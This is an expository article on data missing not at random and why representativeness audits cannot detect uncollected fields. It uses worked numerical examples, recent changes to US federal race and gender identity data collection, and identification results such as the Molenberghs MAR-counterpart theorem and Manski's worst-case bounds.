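# Data Missing Not at Random and the Limits of Dataset Representativeness Audits

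## What a representativeness audit checks and the ways data can be missing

A dataset is a collection of facts that somebody decided to record, usually a table with one row for each person or event and one column, or field, for each kind of fact. Missing data are the facts the table lacks. When facts are missing purely by chance, the main effect is that there is less data. The problem is worse when the reason a value is missing is related to the value itself, as when people with high incomes decline to state their income. Statisticians call such data missing not at random.

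A representativeness audit compares a dataset's make-up with that of a target population, the people or events someone wants to draw conclusions about. An auditor might find that people over 65 make up 8% of the rows but 19% of the population, and conclude that the dataset has too few of them. Survey statisticians have made such comparisons for more than a century, and developers of machine-learning systems now make them too. How much an audit can reveal depends on the way in which data are missing.

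### Three kinds of gap

Suppose a town council posts a questionnaire to every address. A man sleeping on a friend's sofa never receives one, so he has no row in the table even though he belongs to the town. His is a missing record. A woman returns her form with the income box empty, which is a missing value. The form has no question about housing security, so the table has no column for it, and housing security is an uncollected field.

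Anyone looking at the dataset can see the woman's empty cell. Comparing the dataset with a separate count of the town's residents, if someone has one, can reveal the man's absence. Neither check reveals the absent column, because it leaves no empty cells and causes no mismatch with the count.

### Missing completely at random, at random and not at random

Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when an analyst may ignore the process that causes data to be missing. The standard classification of missing data derives from that paper. The definitions in this classification use a response indicator R, as in *Logistic regression with missing responses and predictors* (2023). Let X be what the dataset records about everyone and Y a value that may be missing. R equals 1 if a person's Y is recorded and 0 if it is missing.

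- Missing completely at random (MCAR): P(R = 0 | X, Y) = P(R = 0). Everyone has the same chance of a blank, as when a clerk spills coffee on a random batch of forms.
- Missing at random (MAR): P(R = 0 | X, Y) = P(R = 0 | X). The chance of a blank may differ between people, but only according to facts on record.
- Missing not at random (MNAR): P(R = 0 | X, Y) ≠ P(R = 0 | X). Among people who look alike on record, the chance of a blank still varies with the missing value.

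The middle term, missing at random (MAR), can be confusing at first because MAR data can be missing systematically. Suppose that 1,000 workers return the council's form, all of them state their age, and half are under 35. The younger workers earn 30,000 on average and the older ones 50,000, so the true average is 40,000. Half of the younger workers and 90% of the older ones fill in the income box. If that choice is unrelated to income among people of the same age, the missing incomes are MAR. The plain average of the recorded incomes is about 42,900, which is too high because older workers are overrepresented. Weighting each age group's average by the group's share of all 1,000 workers brings the estimate back to 40,000.

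Now suppose half of the younger workers earn 20,000 and half earn 40,000, and that two thirds of the lower earners answer but only one third of the higher earners do. Half of the younger workers still answer, but their recorded average is about 26,700 instead of 30,000, and the same repair now gives about 38,300 for the whole group. These blanks are MNAR. An auditor who compared the respondents' ages with the town's would get the same table in both cases, and could not tell from the recorded data alone which case is real.

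In the first case the analyst never needed a theory of why people leave boxes empty. Statisticians then call the missingness mechanism ignorable. The reason is a short piece of algebra, which Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, set out with care. Let θ stand for the unknown features of the population, such as average income at each age, and φ for the unknown features of the mechanism. To see how well a pair of values fits, the analyst takes every possible way of filling in the blanks, multiplies the probability of the completed data by the probability that such data would produce this pattern of blanks, and adds up:

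L(θ, φ) = Σ f(completed data; θ) × g(pattern of blanks | completed data; φ)

Under MAR, g has the same value however one fills in the blanks, so it comes out of the sum:

L(θ, φ) = g(pattern of blanks | recorded data; φ) × Σ f(completed data; θ)

Only the second factor contains θ, so the best-fitting θ is the same for every φ, provided the two are distinct, meaning that no value of one rules out any value of the other. Under MNAR, g changes with the filled-in values, so it stays inside the sum, and the analyst has to assume something about g before estimating θ.

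"Ignorable" describes only the missingness mechanism. Seaman and colleagues worry that practitioners think it lets them forget that data are missing, the mistake that produced the figure of 42,900 above. They also found that the literature used "MAR" for two conditions. Rubin's condition concerned only the pattern of missing values that actually occurred. Most later authors required the condition to hold for every pattern that could have occurred, which is necessary for claims about repeated samples. Two statisticians, Heitjan and Diggle, once disagreed in print about whether a dataset with no missing values was MAR, and each was right under his own definition.

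All of this concerns blanks in a column that exists. For an uncollected field, R equals 0 for everybody whatever the value would have been, so the field satisfies the MCAR formula even though the dataset contains none of its values. Leaving a field out can also change the class of other gaps. Suppose people in insecure housing tend to skip the income question and earn less than their neighbours. If the form also has a housing question that everyone answers, housing is part of X and the missing incomes can be MAR. If the form doesn't ask about housing, the same missing incomes are MNAR.

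When a whole record is missing, both X and Y are missing. The analyst then needs figures from outside the dataset to learn who is absent, and an audit provides them.

### What "representative" means

Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, traced the word "representative" through a century of use and found no single meaning. A representative case may be typical, while a representative sample may match the population's proportions, support accurate generalisation, or include every kind of member. Anders Kiær, who proposed representative sampling to the International Statistical Institute in 1895, wanted an "approximate miniature" of the population. A literal miniature would match the population on every variable and every combination of variables. Chasalow and Levy point out that this is impossible because nobody can check them all,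 so somebody has to decide which variables matter.

Early samplers used either correlation or random selection to infer from a match on the chosen variables that a sample also matched the population on others. Correlation works well for estimating the average length of people's right arms from a sample of people whose left arms are of average length. But few pairs of social facts are as closely correlated as the lengths of a person's arms, and practitioners who relied on this method ran into difficulties. The statistician Margaret Hogg held that only a random sample lets one argue from the variables one has tested to those that nobody can test.

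Hogg's condition seldom holds in machine learning. Bergman, Hendricks and colleagues (2023), in *Representation in AI Evaluations*, reviewed 32 papers from the datasets track of a leading 2022 conference. About a third built on or combined existing datasets, and 31% collected data from the web. If an auditor finds that such a dataset matches the population on age, that is good evidence that it also matches on traits closely related to age, but poor evidence about anything else.

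Even on the chosen variables, two of the meanings of representativeness can conflict. A sample can match the population's proportions, or it can include enough of every kind of case to learn from. Bergman and colleagues imagine a hate speech detector for the whole Portuguese-speaking world. A random sample of Portuguese web text would be overwhelmingly Brazilian. "Bicha" is a slur in Brazil but means "queue" in Portugal, and a detector could score well on the proportional sample but fail in Lisbon or Maputo.

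Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, measured the conflict between mirroring and coverage on United States census data. They trained simple models to predict the logarithm of a Californian's income from nine fields, including age, sex, race, education and hours worked. One model learned from all 156,532 people in the training data, and the others from samples a fifth of that size. To build the mirror sample, they divided people into 54 groups by age band, sex and race and drew at random from each in proportion to its size. They used two methods for coverage, one favouring people with few near neighbours in the data and the other favouring sets of people who differed from one another. Native Americans were 0.9% of the Californians, so the mirror sample included roughly 280 of them.

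| Training data | Prediction error in California (mean squared error) | Gap between predictions for White and Native American people |
|---|---|---|
| All training data | 0.7912 | 0.2286 |
| Mirror sample | 0.7915 | 0.2401 |
| Coverage sample, few near neighbours | 0.8321 | 0.1637 |
| Coverage sample, mutually different people | 0.7989 | 0.2144 |

The model trained on the mirror sample was almost as accurate as one trained on five times as much data. The first coverage sample raised the error by about 5% and cut the gap in predicted income between the groups by about a third. A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean better predictions for Native Americans, but a second measure, which accounts for people's actual incomes, moved in the same direction. When Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard applied the Californian models to the other 49 states and Puerto Rico, the first coverage sample instead gave the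 lower error in 41 of the 50 places. Which sample is more representative depends on its intended use, so an auditor who reports a single score has implicitly chosen a use.

The mirror sample also closely matched the full data on hours worked, a field the researchers had not used to form their groups. This fits Hogg's argument, because they drew at random within each group. But they could not make either kind of sample cover a type of person whom the census fields do not distinguish.

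### The steps of an audit

An auditor names the target population, chooses the fields to compare, finds reference figures, and computes and reports the gaps between the dataset and those figures. In *SoUnD Framework*, Díaz, Dev and colleagues (2023) planned such audits for text and images that carry no demographic labels. They tried the plan on two large training datasets: C4, which holds 356 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text, and LAION-400M, which holds 400 million images with captions. The plan covers three questions: who is in the data, what content is in it, and how the two are associated.

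The choice of population can determine an audit's result. *Middletown*, a celebrated 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana, presented the city as about as representative of American life as a city could be. According to Chasalow and Levy, the study left Muncie's growing Black population out of its findings. An audit against the population its investigators had in mind would have found nobody missing. The population for a web crawl is hard to define. Díaz and colleagues start instead from the purpose of a team building a new training set out of C4.

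The auditor next chooses which fields to check, and uncollected fields are missed at this step because the only options are columns the dataset already has or columns that can be constructed from signals in the data. These signals are pronouns and words that name social groups in text, and faces and apparent age in images. Díaz and colleagues tell auditors to ask what signals are available, and note that religion and disability are often invisible in a picture. They also cite the researcher Sara Hooker's observation that every evaluation of a dataset rests on a prior decision about which features to examine. No later calculation can recover a field omitted by that decision. In *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (2025), for example, a coverage score of 1.0 means that every subgroup is present "across all considered attributes", and the attributes are gender,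 race and age. A set of face photographs could therefore score 1.0 without including anyone who is homeless.

Auditors can sometimes add missing attributes to a dataset after it is collected. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) provides a box around each person detected in the whole collection and a label for that person's perceived gender. This method works only for attributes that software can detect in a photograph, and the labels include the software's errors. In the text dataset C4, Díaz and colleagues counted about 80 million male pronouns and just under 50 million female ones, but reported that they could not count nonbinary pronouns because they had no reliable way to tell a singular "they" from a plural. Their counts also cover only the people being written about, and do not show who wrote the text.

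The third step narrows the choice again, since a field is useful for comparison only if someone has published figures for the population. *The Global Representativeness Index* (2026) offers software that scores a table with columns such as country, gender and age group against a benchmark with the same columns. An audit can't compare a field that has no benchmark, even if the dataset includes it. C4's pronouns have no obvious benchmark, and Díaz and colleagues leave open the question of when a skewed distribution becomes a problem.

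The index builds on total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the dataset's shares and the population's. C4's pronouns are about 62% male and 38% female, which would put them 0.12 from an equal split. Even a group with the right share can be too small to learn from, and each added field divides the groups further. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard mention an attempt to balance the people in ImageNet, a standard image collection, that could handle only one attribute at a time because combining attributes left the subgroups too small. Counts also don't show how people are portrayed. For example, terms for old age occur 110,000 times in C4, and "dementia" and "degeneration" are among the words that most often accompany them.

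*The Gold in Bias* (2026) adds two checks, one for whether blanks are more common in some subgroups and one for whether a field, such as a postcode, stands in for another, such as race. The check on blanks would show that the council's younger workers skip the income box more often, but not whether the better paid among them skip it most.

The audit ends with a report, often in a datasheet, a standard set of questions and answers that accompanies a dataset. Race and sex labels may be incomplete, and *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) proposes nine items for auditors to disclose when they are. Readers need a baseline, for instance, to tell the effect of the missing labels from the ordinary variation between runs of an audit. A report may also lead someone to alter the data, which can create new gaps. Díaz and colleagues found that sexual content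 in LAION-400M was so often attached to words for sexual identities that filtering it out could remove nearly half the instances of some of those words.

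## How institutions decide which fields to collect

An auditor can check only the columns that somebody chose to include. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (Ciston, 2025) gives the example of infrared photographs of faces, which capture heat but not eye colour, so the choice of camera determines what the dataset can contain. Institutions make the same sort of choice when they design a form, and public bodies often publish their reasons. Their notices and rules are good evidence of when they added or removed a field and how officials justified the change, though the justification may not be the whole motive.

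### Why fields go uncollected

Many records are created to carry out a specific task. To bill an insurer, a clinic needs the patient's name, diagnosis and treatment, but not whether the patient has secure housing, so researchers who later reuse the bills will find no housing column. Institutions doing similar work can also collect different fields. Ciston cites research by Wouter Van Rossem and Annalisa Pelizza, who found that some European states recorded migrants' education and marital status in more detail than others. They concluded that the differences reflected how each state perceived the migrants.

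Every extra question also takes time and uses up goodwill. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022), in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, consider cost and organisational risk the most likely barriers to collecting demographic data. Customers may be suspicious when a company asks for their race, so the company has to explain why it is asking. It also takes on legal risk by holding the answers.

Some of that risk comes from data protection law. Article 9 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits organisations from processing data that reveal a person's racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, health or sexual orientation, among other things, unless an exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent and research or statistics based on EU or national law, and the EU's AI Act adds a narrow one for detecting bias. Despite these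 exceptions, Andrus and Villeneuve report that most corporate legal teams, unsure what they may ask, advise against collecting such data unless a law requires it. France is stricter about race. In 2007 its Constitutional Council held that studies of discrimination and integration may use objective data but may not rest on race or ethnic origin.

Laws against discrimination can have the same effect, because a company that discovers it treats one group worse, and has no plan to fix this, may have created evidence against itself. Andrus and Villeneuve also cite earlier research finding that institutions generally start collecting a demographic field only once a law or company standard has defined discrimination narrowly enough to enforce. If so, datasets are least likely to have a column for groups whose mistreatment no law yet recognises.

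Answering a question can also put a person in danger. *Fairness for Unobserved Characteristics* (Tomasev, McKee and colleagues, 2021) explains that people whose sexual orientation becomes known without their consent can lose their jobs, be assaulted and, in some countries, be prosecuted or tortured. Where the police already use dating apps to find gay people, leaving sexual orientation out of a dataset may protect the people in it.

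Finally, people may disagree about what the categories should be. That problem runs through the history of the race question in the United States.

### Race and ethnicity in United States statistics

Since 1977, all federal agencies have had to follow minimum race and ethnicity categories set by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House agency that coordinates federal statistics. OMB (2024) traces the directive that set them largely to the government's new duties to enforce civil rights laws, which required data that could be compared across agencies. OMB revised the categories in 1997 and 2024.

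Until 2024 the directive classed people of Middle Eastern or North African descent as White. OMB considered a separate category in 1997 but left the question for further research, because the public did not agree on whether language, geography or something else defined the group. On a form with only the minimum categories, a woman of Lebanese descent would tick "White", so an auditor would see a complete race column and have no way to find her group in it.

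The categories also left gaps in the data. The 1997 standards treated Hispanic or Latino identity as an ethnicity and asked about race separately, and many Latinos did not recognise themselves in any of the listed races. In the 2020 census, 43.5% of the people who identified as Hispanic or Latino, over 23 million, either gave no race or were classified as "Some Other Race" alone. The Census Bureau had tested a single combined question in 2015 on a sample of 1.2 million housing units, and had reinterviewed about 75,000 cases to learn how people preferred to identify. The combined question greatly reduced the use of "Some Other Race" among Hispanic respondents. OMB adopted it in 2024, along with a separate Middle Eastern or North African category.

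Some Afro-Latinos objected that the combined question would lead people to tick only "Hispanic or Latino". The 2015 test found no significant difference in the number of Afro-Latinos. But in interviews with fewer people, about half of the participants chose only the Hispanic category on the combined question, although all of them had chosen both Hispanic and Black when they were recruited. OMB kept the new question and called for more research. A category that helps count one group can cause part of another to be missed, and only testing the form on real respondents will show how many people are affected.

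The number of Americans reporting two or more races rose from 9 million in 2010 to 33.8 million in 2020 (Contreras, 2026, *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline*). The Census Bureau attributes a substantial share of the rise to better question design, coding and processing, and the rest to changes in the population.

The 2024 standards are still in force, but agencies have been slow to apply them. OMB postponed the deadline for agencies to submit plans for the change (OMB, 2025), then postponed it again, to March 2027 (OMB, 2026). The Census Bureau had intended to use the new categories in the 2027 American Community Survey, its largest survey, but announced in May 2026 that it would keep the 1997 categories. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* (2026) publicized the reversal.

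In September 2026 the Bureau went further and proposed to stop asking about race and ethnicity in the 2030 census, although every census since 1790 has included race in some form. The Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) argues on constitutional grounds that the census exists to share out seats in Congress, so it should be "colorblind" and leave out "immaterial personal characteristics, such as race". Contreras also reports two practical reasons: a shorter form might persuade more people to respond, and the government already holds records that could supply some of the answers.

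Under the proposal, the Bureau could still produce statistics on race by asking about it in the American Community Survey and taking it from other records. Critics reply that officials would then be deciding people's race for them, and Contreras notes that the Bureau has not explained how it would produce detailed counts without asking. The comment period closed on 2 November 2026, with 149,928 submissions according to the campaign site Hands Off Our Census (2026). The Bureau must send Congress its list of census topics by 1 April 2027, and Congress makes the final decision.

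Losing the census race question would affect other datasets too. *Commentary Warns Census Race Question Removal Could Create Data Gap* (Grossi, 2026) summarises the sociologist Paul Starr's argument that census counts supply the denominators for birth, death and disease rates, and the benchmark for most government and private sample surveys. Starr also criticises a proposal to end employers' reports on the race and sex of roughly 50 million workers. Without the census figures, an auditor could have a dataset with complete race data but no current census count to compare it with.

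India's government, by contrast, decided in April 2025 that the next census would record everyone's caste, which no Indian census had done in full since 1931.

### Gender identity questions since 2025

On 20 January 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14168, which directs the federal government to recognise only two sexes. On 14 February the Census Bureau asked the Office of Management and Budget for permission to delete gender identity questions from a monthly household survey. The Bureau cited the order, according to Pique Newsmagazine's *Census Bureau under Trump seeks permission to delete questions about gender identity* (2025). Former Bureau director Robert Santos said in NPR's *Census Bureau stopped work on data for protecting trans rights* (2025) that the agency had taken steps to remove such questions from at least four surveys, including the national surveys of crime victims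 and of health.

Many other agencies did the same. The Williams Institute's *Hundreds of federal surveys remove questions about sexual orientation and gender identity* reports that about 360 federal data collections have dropped at least one such question. The institute's detailed report, *Removal of Sexual Orientation and Gender Identity from Federal Data Collections*, adds that at least 60 of them also dropped items on sexual orientation, which the order did not explicitly require. Twenty-three collections, which may overlap with those above, removed one or both subjects from questions about what motivated a bias incident, so a victim who believes that gender identity was the motive may no longer be able to select it.

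Agencies made 83% of the removals through "non-substantive change requests", which OMB can approve without inviting public comment. Only 34 collections went through formal notice and comment. OMB had also let agencies use these requests to adopt the 2024 race categories, but the public had already submitted over 20,000 comments on those categories.

Officials can also remove a field when they publish the data. In September 2026, the US government released a national survey of civil rights in schools without data on nonbinary students or on bullying over gender identity, according to the Associated Press article *Trump administration scrubs data on gender-based bullying from school civil rights survey* (2026).

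These histories give dates, procedures and stated reasons, but they cannot show how large the resulting errors are. To measure the error in a crime survey's current estimate of the risk to transgender people, a researcher would need answers to a question the survey no longer includes. Answers from before 2025 would help only if the risk had stayed the same.

### The dispute over adding fields

People who want more demographic fields argue that nobody can measure harm to a group without knowing who belongs to it. To find out whether a lender wrongly refuses gay applicants more often than straight ones, someone has to know which applicants are gay. Tomasev and colleagues point out that developers usually lack this information, so they cannot compute the standard measures of fairness between groups. A system can still be unfair when the information is missing, because it can use other facts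 that correlate with it. Andrus and Villeneuve give the example of Amazon, which scrapped a tool for screening job applications after it turned out to penalise experience with organisations such as "Women Who Code".

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked for the race of everyone treated for symptoms, but state and local authorities often left it out. The greater vulnerability of Black, Indigenous and Latino people stayed largely hidden until data collection and inference methods improved.

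Andrus and Villeneuve accept that demographic data can help, but doubt that adding a column will help as much as its advocates hope. If a tool for predicting reoffending gives one racial group higher scores, a race column will reveal the difference. But without data on how police and judges treated the people concerned, analysts may mistake the effects of that treatment for a trait of the group. The institution that holds the data also gets to decide what counts as fair. Insurers, for instance, have long defended charging some groups more by arguing that each person should pay for their own risk. Andrus and Villeneuve suggest that small studies and interviews can often uncover unequal treatment instead. They can, but an interview study cannot measure how common the treatment is across a population, which is usually what a regulator or court wants to know.

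The strongest reason for caution is that people can't control how their answers will later be used. In 2019 the US government developed PATTERN, a tool that used prisoners' demographic data and criminal histories to estimate their risk of reoffending and guide their rehabilitation. In March 2020 officials told the Bureau of Prisons to use it to choose which prisoners to move to home confinement during the pandemic, though nobody had collected the data for that purpose. An undocumented immigrant could be deported if their data were put to a new use.

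Supporters of collecting immigration status can argue that leaving it out offers little protection, since an agency can infer it from a person's birthplace, language and contacts. US immigration authorities have bought mobile phone location data to model the movements of undocumented immigrants. But an inference from location data is less certain than a person's own answer on a form, so asking is still dangerous.

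A separate objection is that forms can force people into categories that don't fit them. A form that offers only "male" and "female" will misrecord a nonbinary person, however securely the data is stored. A correct answer can also be unsuited to the purpose. If landlords turn applicants away because of how they look, a column that records how applicants describe their own race will miss some of the discrimination. One response is to improve the categories, and OMB's work on the race question shows that testing can help. Andrus and Villeneuve would also let people update their answers and let groups define themselves. They mention Indigenous tribes that ran their own data collection and rejected "blood quantum", an outside standard that defined membership by ancestry.

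Some American conservatives object to official racial classification itself. The Center for Renewing America, a think tank founded by the current director of OMB, argued in May 2026 that racial targets and racially drawn voting districts depend on official racial categories, and that finer categories lead to more grievances and more such programmes. Supporters point to the data's uses. In Talking Points Memo, Meghan Maury-Fox, who served on the committee behind the 2024 categories, recalled that race data had shown Black and Latino communities using food assistance less than their eligibility would predict. MALDEF (2026), a Latino civil rights organisation, told the Census Bureau that it needs reliable census data to bring and win voting rights cases.

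Andrus and Villeneuve note that automated systems that ignore race have often proved as discriminatory as whatever they replaced. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that leaving out the field makes a decision fair, but it doesn't address the Center's objection to the policies that the figures make possible, and more data could not settle that disagreement.

### What the compromises lose

One compromise is to ask the question of only a sample of the population. Fewer people then have to disclose anything, but the data will include very few members of small groups. In a town where 100 people belong to a minority, a 1% sample will include about one of them.

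Making the answer voluntary respects people's judgement of their own safety, but those with the most to fear may be the most likely to decline. Suppose that 500 of a town's 10,000 adults are gay, and that 40% of them answer a question about sexual orientation, compared with 80% of everyone else. If all the answers are truthful, the survey will record 200 gay people among 7,800 respondents, or about 2.6%, when the true share is 5%. The data are missing not at random, and weighting the respondents by age will not help if the reluctance is the same at every age. Reluctance can also grow suddenly, as it did when users of the dating app Grindr became far less willing to state their HIV status on it after learning that the company had shared this information with analytics firms.

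A trusted outside body can also hold the sensitive field, so that the company under study sees only totals. Meta and Airbnb have both explored such arrangements. Cryptographic methods allow some calculations on data that stay encrypted. The outside body may also merge categories until no combination of answers points to one person, a safeguard called k-anonymity, but merging can erase the small groups that prompted the study. Andrus and Villeneuve warn that all such methods of anonymising data introduce their own biases. Secrecy also doesn't give people any say over the categories or how the results are used. Andrus and Villeneuve therefore suggest data trusts and cooperatives, in which members pool their data and help to govern it, but they doubt that many will form unless someone pressures companies to use them.

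The cheapest compromise is to guess. In many fields the law forbids companies only to ask about a sensitive attribute, and lets them estimate it in order to test for discrimination. A common American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines a person's surname with their area:

P(group | surname, area) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(area | group)

The sign ∝ means the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1 across all groups. For example, if people with a certain surname are 60% White and 40% Black, and a postcode is home to 1 in 10,000 of the country's White people and 3 in 10,000 of its Black people, the products are in the ratio 0.6 to 1.2. The method therefore gives someone with that surname in that postcode a one-third chance of being White and a two-thirds chance of being Black. The formula assumes that surname and area are unrelated within each group.

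The errors in these guesses are systematic. A Black person in a mostly White area is more likely to be classified as White than a Black person with the same surname elsewhere, so a lending study could misclassify applicants whose neighbourhoods are unusual for their group. The method is also limited to six census categories, one of which combines Asian Americans with Pacific Islanders. Inferring sexual orientation carries the same danger that kept institutions from asking about it. In 2017 researchers at Stanford trained a model on 35,326 facial images and reported that it guessed sexual orientation with high accuracy. Critics have since found serious flaws in the work, but Tomasev and colleagues consider better systems plausible and warn that hostile governments could use them on a large scale.

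Estimates of race from names and addresses also depend on someone else having asked people their race, because the method uses census figures. If the 2030 census has no race question, users of the method will have to rely on ageing figures from 2020 or on whatever the Census Bureau can compile from surveys and other records.

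## Mathematical results on what recorded data cannot determine

Official notices show when an institution dropped a field, but not how inaccurate the remaining figures then became. An invented example with known true values lets us calculate the error exactly and see which checks would detect it.

### How an absent column distorts the others

A benefits office has 1,000 claimants and wants to know how many need extra help. Half have unstable housing. Of these, 80% need help, compared with 20% of those in stable housing, so 500 claimants, or 50%, need help overall. Staff ask about need at an appointment. Appointment letters often fail to reach people who move around, so only 20% of those in unstable housing attend, compared with 80% of the rest. Within each housing group, people who need help and people who don't are equally likely to attend.

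| | Unstable housing | Stable housing | All claimants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Claimants who need help | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Claimants whose need staff recorded | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Of these, recorded as needing help | 80 | 80 | 160 |

An analyst who uses only the recorded answers finds 160 people in need out of 500, or 32%. This figure is too low because four fifths of the answers come from people in stable housing, not because anyone lied or hid anything.

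If the office also keeps a housing column for all 1,000 claimants, the analyst can correct the error by weighting each housing group's rate by its true share of claimants, which gives 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50%. The data are MAR because, among people with the same housing, need does not affect whether staff recorded it.

Now suppose the office never asked about housing. The answers and blanks are the same as before, but the data are MNAR. Staff recorded the need of 160 of the 500 people who need help (32%) and of 340 of the 500 who don't (68%), and no remaining column explains the difference. (The figure of 32% appears twice only because both groups happen to number 500.)

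In *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random*, Mathur, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make this dependence on the available columns explicit by defining MAR and MNAR relative to a chosen set of variables. The benefits data are MAR relative to housing and need together, but MNAR relative to need alone. Barring exact coincidences, an analysis that assumes MAR recovers the truth only if MAR holds for the fields of interest and any helper fields taken together. Mathur and colleagues also explain that, given enough data, all methods that assume MAR and nothing more give the same answer. Without the housing column, an analyst would get 32% whether they filled in the blanks, reweighted the answers or fitted a model by maximum likelihood, so agreement among these methods would not show that the figure is right.

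A representativeness audit might not help either. Suppose half the claimants are women, and sex is unrelated to housing and need. The recorded answers then come from 250 women and 250 men, with 80 of each in need. An audit by sex passes because the even split matches the full list of claimants. An audit by housing would fail, since people in unstable housing are 50% of claimants but only 20% of those with a recorded answer. The office cannot run that audit because it has no housing column.

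A field that is missing for everyone also trivially satisfies the formula for missing completely at random (MCAR), so its absence does not by itself indicate a problem. Much of the theory treats such fields separately. Mathur and colleagues call a variable that is never observed "latent", and their main results require every kind of person to have some chance of a complete record.

### When an extra column does harm

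Mathur and colleagues show that using every available column can make matters worse. In an example from the Stockholm Public Health Cohort, they wanted to know whether people who first identified as non-heterosexual were more likely than others to report a different identity years later. Some participants did not answer the follow-up. The researchers had almost complete income data from official registers, and common advice is to use all such columns when filling in missing answers.

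However, they suspected that two unrecorded factors affected income. One was stigma, which can lower the incomes of non-heterosexual people through hiring discrimination and may also influence the identity they later report. The other was parental leave, which lowers income and may make people more available to answer a survey.

Comparing people with the same income links taking leave to other causes of low income, such as discrimination. If two people have the same low income and only one has taken leave, the other's low income is more likely to have a different cause. So within an income level, whether people respond becomes related to stigma, and through stigma to the identities they would have reported, even if they were unrelated before. When the researchers included income, the estimated difference between the two groups consistently shrank, as their causal account predicts. This doesn't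 prove the account, because the missing answers remain unknown.

Mathur and colleagues recommend, by default, using fully recorded columns that causally affect either the values of interest or the chance that those values are missing. Housing does both in the benefits example, whereas income does neither in their account of the Stockholm data. Applying this rule requires some knowledge of causes, which the dataset alone cannot provide. If no available set of columns is sufficient, using a column that affects only the chance of a missing value can increase the error, so they advise comparing results with and without such columns.

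### Two models that fit equally well

An analyst without the housing column cannot tell from the recorded answers alone that the data are MNAR. *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* (Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues, 2008) proves that for any MNAR model fitted to a dataset, there is a MAR model that fits the recorded data exactly as well. The proof shows how to build the MAR model in four steps.

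The first step is to fit a missing-not-at-random (MNAR) model of whether each person needs help and whether staff recorded the answer. Suppose the analyst happens to choose the true model, in which 50% of people need help and staff record the answer for 32% of those who do and 68% of those who don't. For 1,000 claimants, this model predicts 160 recorded as needing help, 340 recorded as not needing it, and 500 blanks, which matches the file exactly.

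The second step is to rewrite the same model so that it first divides people by whether their answer is missing:

P(Y, R) = P(R) × P(Y | R)

The recorded data show that half the people answered and that 32% of them are in need. Under the model, 68% of those who did not answer are also in need, but that figure comes entirely from the model's assumptions.

The third step is to replace that number with the one that MAR requires. Under MAR, people with blanks resemble people with recorded answers who look the same on the remaining columns. Sex is the only remaining column, so the calculation for women is:

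blanks in need = all blanks × (recorded in need ÷ all recorded) = 250 × (80 ÷ 250) = 80

The result for men is the same. Under the new model, therefore, 160 of the 500 blanks are people in need, or 32% instead of 68%.

The last step is to check the fit. The likelihood, which measures how well a model predicts the recorded data, depends only on the chances of the three things the analyst can see:

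L = P(recorded, in need)^160 × P(recorded, not in need)^340 × P(blank)^500

In the original model, these chances are 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.16, 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.34, and 0.5. In the new model, 32% of people need help and staff have the same 50% chance of recording each person's answer, so the chances are 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.16, 0.68 × 0.5 = 0.34, and 0.5. The likelihoods are identical, but the first model implies that 500 claimants need help and the second implies 320.

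The theorem covers any number of columns, including surveys in which people can skip any question, though the replacement values may then require repeated calculation instead of a single formula. In every case there is exactly one MAR counterpart. Molenberghs and colleagues illustrated the theorem with a survey taken before Slovenia's 1990 independence vote. A similar result limits attempts to infer people's preferences from their behavior.

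The theorem implies that a model's good fit can neither support the MAR assumption nor show that data are MNAR. Statisticians sometimes test MAR models against MNAR models, but Molenberghs and colleagues point out that such a test is valid only if the assumed MNAR model is correct. For example, if the recorded incomes in a survey form a bell curve with its upper end cut off, an analyst who assumes that all incomes follow a full bell curve will conclude that high earners refused to answer. But the same data could arise without such refusals if incomes in that population really have that lopsided shape.

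### Worst-case bounds

The two models belong to a continuous range of models that fit the benefits file perfectly. Let p be the true share of claimants who need help. Staff must then have recorded the answers of a fraction 0.16/p of the people in need and 0.34/(1 − p) of the others. Neither fraction can exceed 1, so p must lie between 16% and 66%, and any value in that range fits the file.

| True share in need | Share in need among the blanks | Recording rate for people in need | Recording rate for everyone else |
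|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 0% | 100% | 40% |
| 32% (the MAR counterpart) | 32% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% (the truth) | 68% | 32% | 68% |
| 66% | 100% | 24% | 100% |

The economist Charles Manski reached bounds of this kind in 1989 without modelling the blanks at all. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, derives them from the law of total probability:

P(need) = P(need | recorded) × P(recorded) + P(need | blank) × P(blank)

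In the example, this is 0.32 × 0.5 plus an unknown share × 0.5. The unknown share can be anything from 0 to 1, so the total can be anything from 0.16 to 0.66. The width of the range always equals the share of answers that are missing. For an uncollected field that share is 100%, so the benefits office's file alone is consistent with any percentage of claimants being in unstable housing, from 0% to 100%.

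Economists call these worst-case bounds because they require no assumptions about the missing data and so give the widest possible range, as *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) explains. They are also "sharp", meaning that a narrower range requires additional information or assumptions. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) derives sharp bounds for the average of a variable whose values affect whether they are recorded, and proposes AI-generated measurements as one source of extra information.

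Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't correct the error, because the new records will have blanks too. If the 1,000 claimants were a random sample from a larger population, the usual 95% confidence interval around the 32% would run from about 28% to 36%. With a million claimants recorded the same way, it would run from 31.9% to 32.1%, and the analyst would be more confident in a figure that was still 18 points too low. Manski distinguishes statistical imprecision, which shrinks as a sample grows, from identification problems, which remain however large the sample is.

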